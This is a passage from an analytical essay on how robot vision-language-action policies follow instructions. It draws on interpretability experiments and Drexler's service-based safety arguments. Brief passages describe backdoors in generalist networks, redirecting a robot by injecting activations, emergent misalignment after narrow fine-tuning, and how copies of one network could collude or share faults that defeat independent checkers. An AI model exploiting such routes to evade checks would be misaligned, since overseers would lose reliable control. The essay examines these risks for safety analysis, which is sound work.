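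The first test swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction the same. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old place, which now held the other object. π0.5 usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. This test can't show whether the models went where the robot usually went in that scene or where the named object had stood in training, because the two places were the same.

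The team then kept the scene the same but named a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location for the scene's usual task, which Zhang and colleagues call the scene shortcut. π0 and π0-FAST, two older relatives of π0.5, went to where the newly named object had stood in its own training recordings, even though it now stood elsewhere. π0.5 did the same in most trials. This is the instruction shortcut. For example, if asked for milk in a scene where it has always fetched soup, a robot with the scene shortcut goes for the soup, while one with the instruction shortcut goes to where the milk used to be and grabs whatever is there.

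These results seem to disagree about π0.5, which went for the scene's usual object in Jiang and colleagues' test but followed the name to a remembered place in Grant and colleagues'. Both could be right, because Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the arm went for, and a robot heading for the milk's old place will appear to be going for the soup if the soup is now there. The two teams may also have used differently trained copies. With normal instructions on the Object suite, π0.5 succeeded 91 percent of the time for Grant and colleagues and 98.2 percent for Jiang and colleagues, so the copies or the test conditions can't have been identical. The teams still agree on the practical question. Zhang and colleagues also ran π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives LIBERO scenes new but feasible instructions, and in its Object scenes the robot reached the requested object first in only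 7.4 percent of trials.

π0.5 still does more than recall places. In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the Goal suite and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 percent of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 percent of those that had moved further. OpenVLA-OFT reached 5 percent or fewer at every distance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sets off towards a remembered place and then corrects its movement using what it sees near the gripper, which would explain why it copes with small moves better than large ones.

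### Rewording the request

A good service should also tolerate different ways of asking for the same thing. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* examined this in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's Long suite. It replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, such as "fruit" for "apple". It also reversed directions, named objects that appear in no LIBERO scene, and removed the instruction. The study measured how strongly each change affected the error in the models' predicted movements, without running a robot.

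Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left". They reacted much less to rewording or to the naming of an object that wasn't there. Low sensitivity to synonyms is desirable, but a robot asked for a missing object ought to do something different. The reaction to reversed directions is ambiguous because the researchers compared every prediction with the original recording, so a robot that correctly reached for the other plate would look the same as a confused one. The results for π0.5 are less reliable than those for GR00T N1.7, because the quick approximation behind most of the results hardly correlated with a more exact method on π0.5.

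Rewording appears more harmful in tests that run the robot. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies on the Goal suite and tested them on 4,092 episodes with rewritten instructions for the same physical tasks. π0.5's success rate fell from 93 percent to 73.6 percent, and SmolVLA's fell from 72 percent to 4.47 percent.

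Several differences could explain why one study found little sensitivity to rewording and the other found a lot. In the Long suite, a policy can infer the task from the scene even if the wording is unfamiliar, but in the Goal suite it can't. One study swapped single words, while the other rewrote verbs, object descriptions, or both. Small prediction errors can also add up as a robot acts on successive predictions, which a test of isolated moments can't detect.

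Yin and Zhang also checked whether rewording made the policies pick the wrong task. For each reworded instruction, they compared the policy's predicted movement with its movements for the standard instructions of all ten tasks. The predicted movement was closest to the one for the right task 94.1 percent of the time for π0.5 and 51.6 percent for SmolVLA, where chance would be 10 percent. SmolVLA therefore often moved in roughly the right way for the reworded instruction, but it almost never completed the task.

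Their results also show that language can control these policies. In the Goal suite, a version of π0.5 that they modified succeeded 75.59 percent of the time on reworded instructions. When they gave its main language input the instruction for a different task, success on the original task fell to 2.88 percent. SmolVLA succeeded 72 percent of the time with standard wording, and it must have used the instruction to do so, because the scene is the same for all ten tasks. On the Object suite, however, SmolVLA went to the usual place in the scene whichever object Zhang and colleagues named. The same design can use the instruction to choose a task when its training data require this, and use the instruction as little more than a signal to start when they don't.

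Differences between suites explain most of the pattern, and fine-tuning probably explains much of the rest. They can't explain why OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96 percent of the time with an empty instruction on the same suite where SmolVLA always failed. The two models differ in size, architecture and training, and no experiment here varied only one of these factors at a time.

### A broken interface and a lasting habit

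In practice, these policies do not act only on request. A program starts the network, and in a familiar scene the objects on the tabletop, rather than the request, can determine what the policy does. In the table of specialists described earlier, a rule κ read the task input g and picked a specialist. With the scene shortcut, the rule in effect reads the observations h instead. With the instruction shortcut, it reads g but picks a location on the tabletop, which may no longer hold the right object.

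None of this turns the service into an agent. If a vending machine gives out crisps whichever button we press, we conclude that it is faulty, not that it has the goal of distributing crisps. The robot that fetches soup when asked for milk still delivers a bounded result and stops when the program ends the episode. It fails the part of Drexler's definition that concerns the client, because the client didn't get the result they wanted.

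The fault still weakens the safety case for such services, because the instruction is one obvious way to limit a generalist from outside, and the "do not" trials suggest that it works poorly for a policy like π0.5. A robot that has always emptied a particular bin might empty it again after its owner has asked it not to, and the owner would need a stop button or a supervising program to prevent this.

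A habit of this kind resembles a persistent goal in that it stays in the weights and operates across episodes without being requested each time. But these habits mostly concern movements, whereas a goal concerns an outcome. A system trying to obtain salad dressing would search for the missing bottle, or at least refuse the soup. The robot that Zhou and colleagues tested closed its gripper on empty air. Moving the objects exposes the habit, as it did in the calculation with the two cups. The habits also differ from scene to scene, and none of these experiments found a policy that kept pursuing one outcome regardless of the instruction or how the objects were arranged.

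### Few scenes, broad training and real robots

One could object that these experiments mainly reveal a bad benchmark. LIBERO has only a few scenes, and Zhou and colleagues point out that its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. A policy can succeed on such tasks by memorising, so its failures may not be good evidence about policies trained on varied data. The Goal suite supports the objection, since the same designs follow standard instructions well when they can't infer the task from the scene.

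Jiang and colleagues only partly answer it with their tests on real robots. The tests show that the problem isn't an artefact of simulation, but each of the six scenes had its own usual target, so the robots faced much the same repetition as in LIBERO.

Lian and colleagues looked for the shortcut in broader data from BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real-robot recordings. A model trained without the instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a model trained with them. They take this as a sign that a model can infer a good deal about the instruction from the scene even in varied data, though the gap also means that the instructions carried some information the images lacked. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look quite different from the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while a standard model with them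 succeeded 55.2 percent of the time. Lian and colleagues then changed the training to favour actions from which one could infer more about the instruction than from the scene alone. Success rose to 66.5 percent with no new data, which suggests that ordinary imitation had not made full use of the instructions.

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from π0.7, which its developers present as a steerable policy. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, in messy rooms where it could have done many other things. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. It also handled unusual descriptions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", better than the older models, which did much worse on them than on plainly worded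 requests.

Ai and colleagues also built two tests around the scene shortcut. Their recordings of robots clearing tables always showed rubbish going in the bin and dishes in a tub, so they asked π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. The recordings also showed food going from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way, so they asked for the reverse. π0.7 did significantly better than the older models on both tasks. These tests are close to the one Jiang and colleagues used, because a clear request conflicts with what the robot has always done.

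For the microwave task, though, π0.7 needed subgoal images from the separate image generator. As with folding shirts on the UR5e, part of the ability lay outside the policy, so we should credit the combined system with following the instruction.

These results all come from the company that makes π0.7, on its own robots, and they include only two reversed tasks. Ai and colleagues don't report how π0.7 responds to an empty instruction, nonsense or "do not". Its response to an empty instruction would be harder to interpret than the other models' responses, because its training randomly removed parts of the prompt so that it could work with whatever remained. If it acted without an instruction, it would be doing roughly what its developers trained it to do.

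Steerability may also be easy to lose. π0.5 had broad training too, but the copies that failed on LIBERO had since been fine-tuned on a small set of scenes. Jiang and colleagues found that this fine-tuning made the network's representations of instructions group more by scene and less by the object named. Ai and colleagues note that the best-performing policies are often ones engineers have fine-tuned for a particular job. An engineer who fine-tunes a steerable policy on one task in one kitchen may end up with a robot that does that task regardless of the instruction.

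## Experiments that alter the network

Fine-tuning a policy on a few scenes can change how it responds to instructions, but success rates don't show what changed inside the network or whether a change made for one task affects the others. Researchers can learn more by overwriting the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), which has an effect only while they keep intervening, or by changing its weights, which has a lasting effect. If an alteration aimed at one task also changes how the policy does other tasks, those tasks rely on some of the same parts of the network; otherwise, the skills are probably separate.

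### Writing one task's state into another

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer hands on a list of numbers for every token. In activation injection, a researcher records these numbers while the policy does task A. The researcher then runs the policy on task B and, at every step, replaces the numbers in some layers with the recorded ones:

h_B(ℓ, t) ← h_A(ℓ, t)

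Here ℓ is the layer and t is the step. The rest of the network computes as usual. Grant and colleagues did this to the five vision-language-action models they had tested with empty instructions. In π0.5, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that represent the actions in a chunk. The cameras still showed the scene for task B.

To score the result, they compared the direction of each movement with the movements the policy normally makes in the two tasks:

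Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If an injected movement has a cosine of 0.9 with task A's movement and 0.2 with task B's, Δ is 0.7 and the movement counts for A. The main results exclude near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. The table also gives an alternative count for each model.

| Model | Episodes | Followed task A | Alternative count | Completed task B |
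|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6%, near-ties included | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5%, near-ties included | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9%, near-ties included | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%, using the gripper's velocity | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | None, since its scoring has no near-ties | 0.0% |

Only π0.5's result is equally strong on both counts. When Grant and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size into π0.5, 45.5 percent of 200 episodes counted as following task A, which is about what chance would give. The averages for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are not much higher than that, but results varied widely within each model. SmolVLA followed task A 78.6 percent of the time after injection into its action expert and 25.6 percent after injection into its vision-language backbone. GR00T N1.5 followed task A in 85.6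 percent of episodes on LIBERO's Goal suite and 33.3 percent on the Long suite.

Even the result for π0.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. Very little computation comes after the last layer, so whatever a researcher injects there largely determines the movement. When Grant and colleagues also reused the random noise from which the action expert had started in task A, the output matched the recorded actions exactly. Injection this late in the network is therefore close to replaying the recorded actions.

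If the network were a set of separate specialists, copying a whole layer would copy the active specialist's state and the inactive state of the rest, and the robot would still do task A. So the experiment shows that the last layers of π0.5 hold a complete movement, and that nothing after them checks it against the scene. It doesn't show whether the tasks share skills.

Grant and colleagues also mixed the recorded state with the live one in seven pairs of tasks, with five episodes for each pair. When the recorded state made up a quarter of the mixture, the robot followed task A in only 4 of 35 episodes, but its success at task B fell from 34 episodes to 19. When it made up half, the robot followed task A in 34. Task A's state seems to have had a disproportionate influence, because an even mixture should have produced many more ties if the network had averaged the two movements. Even with the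 recorded steps shuffled, 87 percent of 54 episodes counted as following task A, so the score seems to reflect a general pull towards task A's movements as much as a precise path.

### The arm that went to the old position

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded 76.2 percent of the time. They then injected the state recorded during block stacking while the prompt asked the robot to put a soft toy in a bowl. The arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the task that the prompt hadn't named.

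Next, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper once and released. If another block was there, the arm picked that up. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues describe the injected state as a motor program bound to coordinates in the workspace. The description is accurate, but a played-back recording would also go to the object's old position. When they gave the policy the task in its prompt and injected nothing, it reached for the object in its new place, so the intact policy could adjust to the move, at least on this robot. The tests that moved objects without altering the network are better evidence that policies rely on remembered places.

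When the injected recording ran out, the arm then repeated fragments of its training tasks in the places where it had learned them. The weights evidently hold lasting habits of movement that can run without a matching request. A system with a persistent goal would more likely have returned to the job if it was unfinished, or stopped if it was done.

### Reading and setting the choice of task

If a policy ignores its instruction, the instruction may be lost in the network, or it may be present without affecting the movement. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the network's activations. In all five models, a probe on the late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99 percent accuracy.

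The kinds of prompt in that test included the correct instruction, an empty one, one with "don't" in front, and one that named the wrong object. Telling an empty string from a sentence doesn't require much understanding, so the 99 percent shows only that some trace of the prompt survives. In a harder test, Jiang and colleagues trained a probe to identify which object the instruction named, and it was almost always right, both before and after fine-tuning. But they read the activations at the instruction's own tokens, where one would expect the object's name to survive.

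Jiang and colleagues also used attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others, to estimate the instruction's share of what the action module draws on. For π0.5 the share was between 25.6 and 27.9 percent on LIBERO, 9.7 percent on real robots and about 1.7 percent on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms. Camera images or the robot's own joint positions made up most of the rest. A small share doesn't prove that the instruction has little influence, since choosing one of ten tasks takes less than four bits. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that their measure identifies the cause of the failures.

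A stronger test is to insert a task choice into the network's activations and see whether the robot carries it out. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words of the same token length. They recorded the backbone's activations under the real instruction and under the filler, then added the difference to one layer while the robot still had only the filler. The edit was a single direction shared by every instruction token in π0.5, but it varied from token to token in the other models.

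| Model | Filler only | Filler and edit | Filler and random edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 75% | 4% | 93% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 93% | 10% | 91% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 56% | 3% | 96% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52% | 0% | 92% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 27% | 20% | 100% |

In four of the five models, a small edit was enough to choose the task. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert and processes images and instructions together in one stack of layers. The edit restored a task that the policy already did in that scene, with no competing instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that an edit could make π0.5 fetch milk in a scene where it has always fetched soup.

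The result fits the bundle view quite well, because the edit seems to supply roughly what the rule κ would, namely the number of a specialist. But it also fits the view that the policy has a unified competence, because a skilled person needs only a few words to know which job to do. So a compact task signal doesn't show how separate the selected skills are.

### Choosing a goal and producing a movement

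Grant and colleagues argue that the backbone chooses the goal and the action expert produces the motion. Their clearest evidence comes from SmolVLA. Injecting another task's state into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting it into the backbone usually made the arm stall until time ran out. They also tested how well a probe could recover the physical state of the robot and its surroundings. The probe recovered 58 percent of what was recoverable in principle when applied to the action expert, and 13 percent when applied to the backbone.

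The evidence from π0.5 is weaker. A classifier identified the task with at best 76.4 percent accuracy from the backbone's activations and 66.4 percent from the action expert's, so the expert's activations also contain information about the task. In a small test on five pairs of tasks, Grant and colleagues replaced only the 20 numbers, out of 1,024, that best distinguished the goals in the expert's last layer. In three of the pairs, the robot still did its original task every time, although replacing all 1,024 numbers had usually made it fail. They interpret this as evidence that goal and motion occupy different parts of the same layer, but it may also mean that those 20 numbers don't matter much at that point.

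Language doesn't enter every model in the same place. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* used a gentler relative of injection called activation patching. It ran a model on a changed instruction, restored the original activation in one layer, and measured how far the error in the predicted movement changed:

effect(ℓ) = error with layer ℓ restored − error with nothing restored

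In GR00T N1.7, the layers that mattered most occurred at regular intervals, following the same pattern as the layers that take input from the backbone. In π0.5, the most important layers were the earliest ones and a few later ones. π0.5 was more sensitive to changes in verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to changes in nouns. Because the two models differ in many ways, the study presents the link between these results and the models' designs as a hypothesis.

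This division by function is closer to Drexler's idea of components with different roles than to his picture of one system for each service. Unlike in his idea, though, the components learned their roles largely in training and can't work without each other.

### Features that several tasks use

Reed and colleagues' map of Gato's activations placed related tasks close together. The map's held-out task, swinging up a pole on a cart, also gave the best evidence of transfer between domains, so in this one case nearness on the map coincided with transfer.

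*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a network that learned a vector for each of 80 simulated tasks. The vectors for robot-arm tasks formed one group, and those for tasks with walking or balancing bodies formed another. Within the robot-arm group, the vectors for tasks with similar actions, such as pushing, pulling, opening and closing, tended to be near each other.

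Maps like these show resemblance but don't establish shared machinery, and small distances on them can be misleading. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports that the reversed directions, which strongly affected GR00T N1.7's movements, barely changed the overall arrangement of its activations. Two states can therefore be close together on a map and still send the arm to opposite sides of the table.

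Researchers can look for smaller shared parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large collection. For an activation h, it computes

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b

W and b are learned numbers, z lists how strongly each feature is present, and ĥ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. In π0.5, each activation has 1,024 numbers, and the collection holds at least 4,096 features. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these autoencoders and found features linked to 79 concepts, such as "put", "open" and "bowl".

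Some features are active in several tasks. On the Long suite, one feature in π0.5 perfectly separated the seven tasks that involve putting something somewhere from the three that don't. The feature appears to represent a skill those seven tasks share, but Grant and colleagues had searched for features that distinguish tasks in this way. There are 120 ways to pick seven tasks out of ten, so among several thousand features a few dozen might fit the pattern by chance.

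Switching features off is a better test of what the robot relies on. In a test of π0.5 on the Object suite, the robot succeeded 93 percent of the time with or without the feature that Grant and colleagues chose for its link to a concept. Switching off a feature that tracked the movement itself reduced success by 14 percentage points. The feature that best labels a concept may therefore indicate what the robot is doing without helping to produce it.

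The models also differ in how much such losses affect them. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 92 percent of the concept-task combinations they tried in OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 54 percent in π0.5 and 28 percent in SmolVLA. OpenVLA-OFT probably spreads each concept over many features. In most layers of π0.5's action expert, removing one feature lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points in 40 percent or more of the combinations. These failures suggest that tasks share machinery, but a large enough disturbance can break a movement without showing which tasks normally use the damaged part.

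Some evidence also points to separation. Grant and colleagues trained an autoencoder on X-VLA in LIBERO. It accounted for 99 percent of the variation in X-VLA's first layer there, but only 34 percent when X-VLA controlled a different arm in another simulated benchmark. Halfway through the network, it accounted for none of the variation in that second benchmark. The policy seems to use different internal features in the two settings. If the two copies of X-VLA were fine-tuned separately, though, that training could explain much of the difference.

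The best evidence of recombination inside a network comes from a study of π0 by Quanyi Li (2026), which Grant and colleagues summarise. Li averaged the internal states that two instructions produced and mixed them:

h = (1 − λ)·h_A + λ·h_B

The mixture made the robot chain parts of both tasks into a task it had not learned. A table with one entry per task couldn't do this, since a blend of two entry numbers doesn't point to a third entry. Li also found that π0 connects the names of objects with where they stood in the demonstrations. Recombining tasks may therefore be as simple as going to one remembered place and then to another.

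### Changing the weights

Injection can't show whether learning one task affects the others, because it leaves the weights alone. The cleaner test, which trains a policy further on one task i and measures its success on each other task j, gives a score for every pair:

G(i → j) = S_j(after training on i) − S_j(before)

The test also needs a second copy, trained for the same number of steps on the tasks the policy has already learned, to measure how much extra training alone changes the scores.

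Grant et al. and Jiang et al. changed the weights of robot policies, but they compared the networks' activations rather than their success on old tasks. Grant et al. gave identical images to four copies of OpenVLA-OFT, each fine-tuned on a different LIBERO suite. On a scale where 1 is identical, the similarity of the copies' average activations was 0.998 to 0.999 in the middle of the network and 0.973 to 0.992 in the last layer. Changing how the model produces actions had a larger effect. Similarity in the last layer was 0.917 to 0.938 between OpenVLA-OFT and the original OpenVLA, which outputs actions as separate tokens.

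The copies appear to share a base and differ mainly near the output, which supports the comparison with apps on an operating system. But the fine-tuning method makes only limited adjustments to the original weights, so some of the similarity comes from the method. The reversed directions in GR00T N1.7 also show that a small change in activations can have a large effect. And if every task passes through the same last layers, training on one task would be most likely to disturb another in those layers.

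Jiang and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning had shifted the representation of instructions towards the scene. They divided the activations in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene and the named object explained. If both together explain 90 percent of the variation and the object alone explains 70 percent, the scene's own contribution is 20 percent. After fine-tuning, the scene's own contribution rose and the object's fell in all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. A probe could still recover the object's name, so fine-tuning had rearranged the information without erasing it.

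More data of the same kind doesn't seem to change the policy's state much. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations of the Goal suite. Each of the three copies succeeded in at least 97 of 100 attempts, and injection redirected each one in 54 of 54 episodes. Grant and colleagues predict that more varied data would make a policy harder to redirect, and they support this by citing work by Swann and colleagues (2026) on individual features.

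Researchers disagree about where fine-tuning does its damage. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned π0.5 failed on a real robot when objects moved, and they blamed changes in the part of the network that processes images. Grant and colleagues think the problem lies later, in the part that produces movements, because they could still recover the prompt with probes. But their probes mostly tested which kind of prompt the network had received, and a network could retain that information while losing accuracy about where an object is. Researchers could settle this by restoring the original image-processing weights in the fine-tuned copy and testing the robot again.

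Merging weights is one possible way to keep old skills. If θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for the weights after it, a merged network uses

θ = (1 − λ)·θ₀ + λ·θ₁

with λ between 0 and 1. If the merged network does well on old and new tasks alike, the change that taught the new skill is compatible with the old ones. If success on the old tasks returns only as the new skill disappears, the two compete for the same weights. The studies by Grant and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues don't include this test.

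They don't test backdoors either. A backdoor is a hidden response trained into a network that otherwise behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Tampering with one specialist network would leave the others unaffected, but a backdoor in a generalist could in principle affect any task, and engineers who fine-tuned the network for a new job might inherit it without knowing. Grant and colleagues point out a related risk, that someone with access to a robot's internal activations could use injection to redirect it without any training.

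Beckmann and Butlin describe language models that took on a malicious persona after being fine-tuned on insecure code, a phenomenon researchers call emergent misalignment. This is evidence that the effects of a narrow change in weights can spread. If the models had stored coding and conversation as separate skills, training on code could not have changed how they converse.

Evidence from language models doesn't establish that robots behave this way. A similar effect is possible in a vision-language-action model because its backbone was trained on text. But demonstrations of sloppy folding contain little that suggests a character, so a policy might learn only to fold badly. To test this, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a policy on careless folding and another on careful folding, for the same number of steps, and compare how roughly the two handle cups. If only the first copy became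 rough with cups, carelessness would have spread as a general trait. If both did, the extra training would be the more likely cause.

### One network behind many services

How far skills and faults are shared matters for one of Drexler's main safety arguments. He argued in 2019 that people could use very capable question-answering systems without trusting any one of them, by making it hard for them to collude. In his scheme, several systems compete to propose solutions, and others compete to find what is wrong or misleading in them. The systems differ in ability, knowledge and role, and keep no memory of earlier rounds.

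Under those conditions, a deceptive proposal succeeds only if every critic stays silent. A critic that gains by exposing flaws has a reason to speak up, and without memory, no proposer can promise to reward a critic's silence later. Drexler concluded that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt, and that a set of systems could be trustworthy even if none of its members were.

Generalist policies meet the memory condition by default, since their history disappears at the end of an episode. They do badly on diversity if one set of weights plays every role. Copies of one network can coordinate without communicating. A copy that proposes a plan and a copy that reviews it have learned the same things, so each is likely to respond in ways that suit the other. This doesn't give them a shared aim, but if training had left an unwanted aim in the weights, every copy would have it.

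Faults are a more immediate concern than goals, because copies can share a fault without any of them having a goal. Suppose a planner proposes an unsafe grasp in 10 cases out of 100. If an independent checker misses 10 percent of unsafe grasps, one gets through. If the checker runs on the planner's weights and misses 80 percent of the unsafe grasps, eight get through.

Separate weights don't guarantee independence either. Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 failed one task in LIBERO's Long suite under all 25 of a set of consecutive starting conditions, though it succeeded 23 and 20 times out of 25 under the sets on either side. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed all 25, and SmolVLA did poorly on part of the neighbouring range too. The three models have different designs and makers, but all were trained on LIBERO's demonstrations, which may explain the shared failure. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in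 23 of the 25. The 25 conditions may amount to a single arrangement of the objects, so this may be one shared fault rather than 25. A checker built from X-VLA would not have caught it, but one built from OpenVLA-OFT probably would have.

Drexler replied in 2023 that developers can make general models diverse through training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, and that lasting memory and communication between models are both optional. This is reasonable for language models, since a developer can fine-tune one copy to find errors, reward it for finding them, and give it documents that the copy making proposals hasn't seen.

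For robot policies, how well the reply works depends on whether the copies are given new prompts or fine-tuned. A new prompt gives a copy a new role but no new knowledge, and in a familiar scene the policy may do its usual task regardless of the prompt. If Grant and colleagues are right about how the policy divides the work, a new prompt mainly changes which goal the backbone chooses, and the same action expert produces the movements. A fault in judging distances would then remain under every prompt. Fine-tuning can change more, but the four copies of OpenVLA-OFT remained very similar internally even after training on different suites.

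Policies that output only movements can't comment on one another's plans. A critic has to be a model that can assess a plan or a camera image, and engineers can choose one with a different backbone and different training data. Someone who runs a generalist robot can still use Drexler's safeguard, but they would have to build or buy a second network, because the prompt can't provide it.

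## Systems in use and where a lasting goal can come from

Engineers surround a policy with other programs and networks to do more than check its plans. A bare policy loses its task and history when an attempt ends, so something outside it must keep track of any job that takes more than one instruction. That outside part can also hold a goal for as long as its owner likes.

### A wrapper that keeps a kitchen clean

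Take a frozen policy π_θ(a | h, g), where θ stands for its weights. A wrapper is a program around the policy with three parts: a memory m, a rule S that picks the next instruction from the memory, and a rule U that updates the memory after each observation o. At time t the system computes

g_t = S(m_t)

a_t ~ π_θ(a | h_t, g_t)

m_{t+1} = U(m_t, o_{t+1})

S turns the memory into an instruction. The policy samples an action for that instruction, the robot carries it out, and U records what the cameras then show. Only the policy uses the weights θ, and neither S nor U changes them.

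Suppose an owner writes one sentence into the memory at eight in the morning, "keep the kitchen clean until ten tonight", and goes out. S and U could be a few hand-written rules or a language model. The day might go like this:

| Time | What the cameras show | What U records | What S instructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Clean counter, empty sink | Nothing to do | Nothing |
| 8:40 | Two cups on the counter | Two cups to clear | "Put the cup in the sink", twice |
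| 13:10 | A spill on the counter | A spill, no attempts yet | "Wipe the counter" |
| 13:12 | The spill is still there | One failed attempt | "Wipe the counter" |
| 16:30 | A cup on the counter, a box in front of the sink | A cup to clear, sink blocked | "Move the box aside", then "Put the cup in the sink" |
| 22:00 | Clean counter | Time is up | Nothing, and the program stops |

The policy makes six attempts that day. Each time it receives an instruction, acts on it and does not retain it, and its weights do not change during the day. The whole system has still worked towards one outcome for fourteen hours. No person asked the robot to move the box. S issued that instruction because the box stood between the robot and the sink, so the system even chose a means to its end.

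The goal is stored in the system's memory. If the owner replaced the policy with a different one at noon, the system would go on cleaning, but it would stop if the owner kept the policy and erased the memory. After eight o'clock, g is an internal variable of the larger system, which takes no task from outside. The larger system can also adapt in a way that the frozen policy generally can't. If wiping stopped working, a wrapper with suitable rules could try a different instruction, which is the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

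People have good reason to build wrappers. Suppose a job takes n instructions in a row and the policy carries out each one with probability p. A program that issues the instructions without checking finishes the job with probability pⁿ, which is about 35 percent for ten instructions at 90 percent each. If it checks the result and allows up to r attempts at each step, the probability becomes

(1 − (1 − p)^r)ⁿ

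With two attempts per step, the same policy finishes about 90 percent of the time. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that the robot can try again after each one, which it can't do if it drops a glass and breaks it. Even so, adding a small memory can improve a mediocre policy more than a lot of extra training might.

### How π0.7 gets its next subtask

The system around π0.7 already contains most of this construction. Besides the policy, it has a network that Ai and colleagues call the high-level policy. This network takes the camera images, the overall task and a list of the subtasks so far, and returns the next subtask in words. In the notation above, m is the task plus the list, U appends each new subtask to the list, and S is the network, which takes the camera images as well as m.

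Ai and colleagues trained this network partly on coached attempts, like the one in which a person talked the robot through using an air fryer. They paired what the robot saw with what the person said next, then fine-tuned π0.7 on those pairs so that it produced the instructions itself. They did this for five tasks without collecting new movement recordings, and the autonomous system roughly matched the results of live coaching.

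The network that chooses the steps therefore has the same architecture as the network that performs them, and much of the same training. For more familiar jobs, π0.7 may not need an orchestrator. When Ai and colleagues gave it only the instruction "take out the trash", it carried out the whole long job. The order of the steps must then have come from the weights, in response to that sentence and the changing scene.

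The policy's own memory covers only a few seconds, which was enough for it to match or beat specialists that the company had fine-tuned for tasks requiring a memory of earlier observations. The list of past subtasks covers a whole job, and coached jobs like the air fryer take up to five minutes. The list is ordinary text, so a person can read it as it grows. The printed procedure starts each run with a new task and a new first observation, and it has no step that carries the list over to the next run.

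Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 likewise has a separate model above the robot policy. Neither arrangement alone gives the robot a standing goal, because a person still supplies the overall task. But anyone with such a system could replace "load the air fryer" with "keep the kitchen clean" without changing the policy, if the high-level network could produce sensible steps for the new goal.

### General AI agents at the controls

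An orchestrator doesn't have to hand its instructions to a policy trained for robots. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language-action models with three general AI agents (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7) on real robots in September and October 2026. The general agents received no fine-tuning or demonstrations.

On each turn, the agent gets the current camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. It replies with one of three commands, which move the robot to new joint positions, declare the job done, or give up. Every move must include a one- or two-sentence note on what the agent observes and why it chose that motion. The program keeps the images from the two latest observations and only the text of older observations. The transcript serves as m, and the same model chooses both the next step and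 the movement that carries it out.

A trial ends when the agent reaches 30 model calls or 800 control steps, when it declares the job done, or when the person running the test stops a dangerous attempt. Declaring the job done doesn't count as success. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to trust any feedback the human supervisor sends during the run.

For each comparison, an evaluator made up a task from whatever was at hand in a place such as a home, library or factory. Two systems then attempted it in turn on the same robot, and the evaluator didn't know which was which. In 901 comparisons between an agent and a vision-language-action model, the agent got further in 394, the vision-language-action model in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by 12.1 percentage points of task progress and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0, but Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5, so only some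 of the agents had an advantage.

None of the systems was reliable. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six kinds, such as stacking or opening things, and no system succeeded more than 13 percent of the time on any kind. Across all systems, success was 30.7 percent on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4 percent on the hardest. At those rates, a robot pursuing a goal all day would mostly fail, even when it retried. Today's robots may lack lasting goals partly because nobody would gain much by giving them one.

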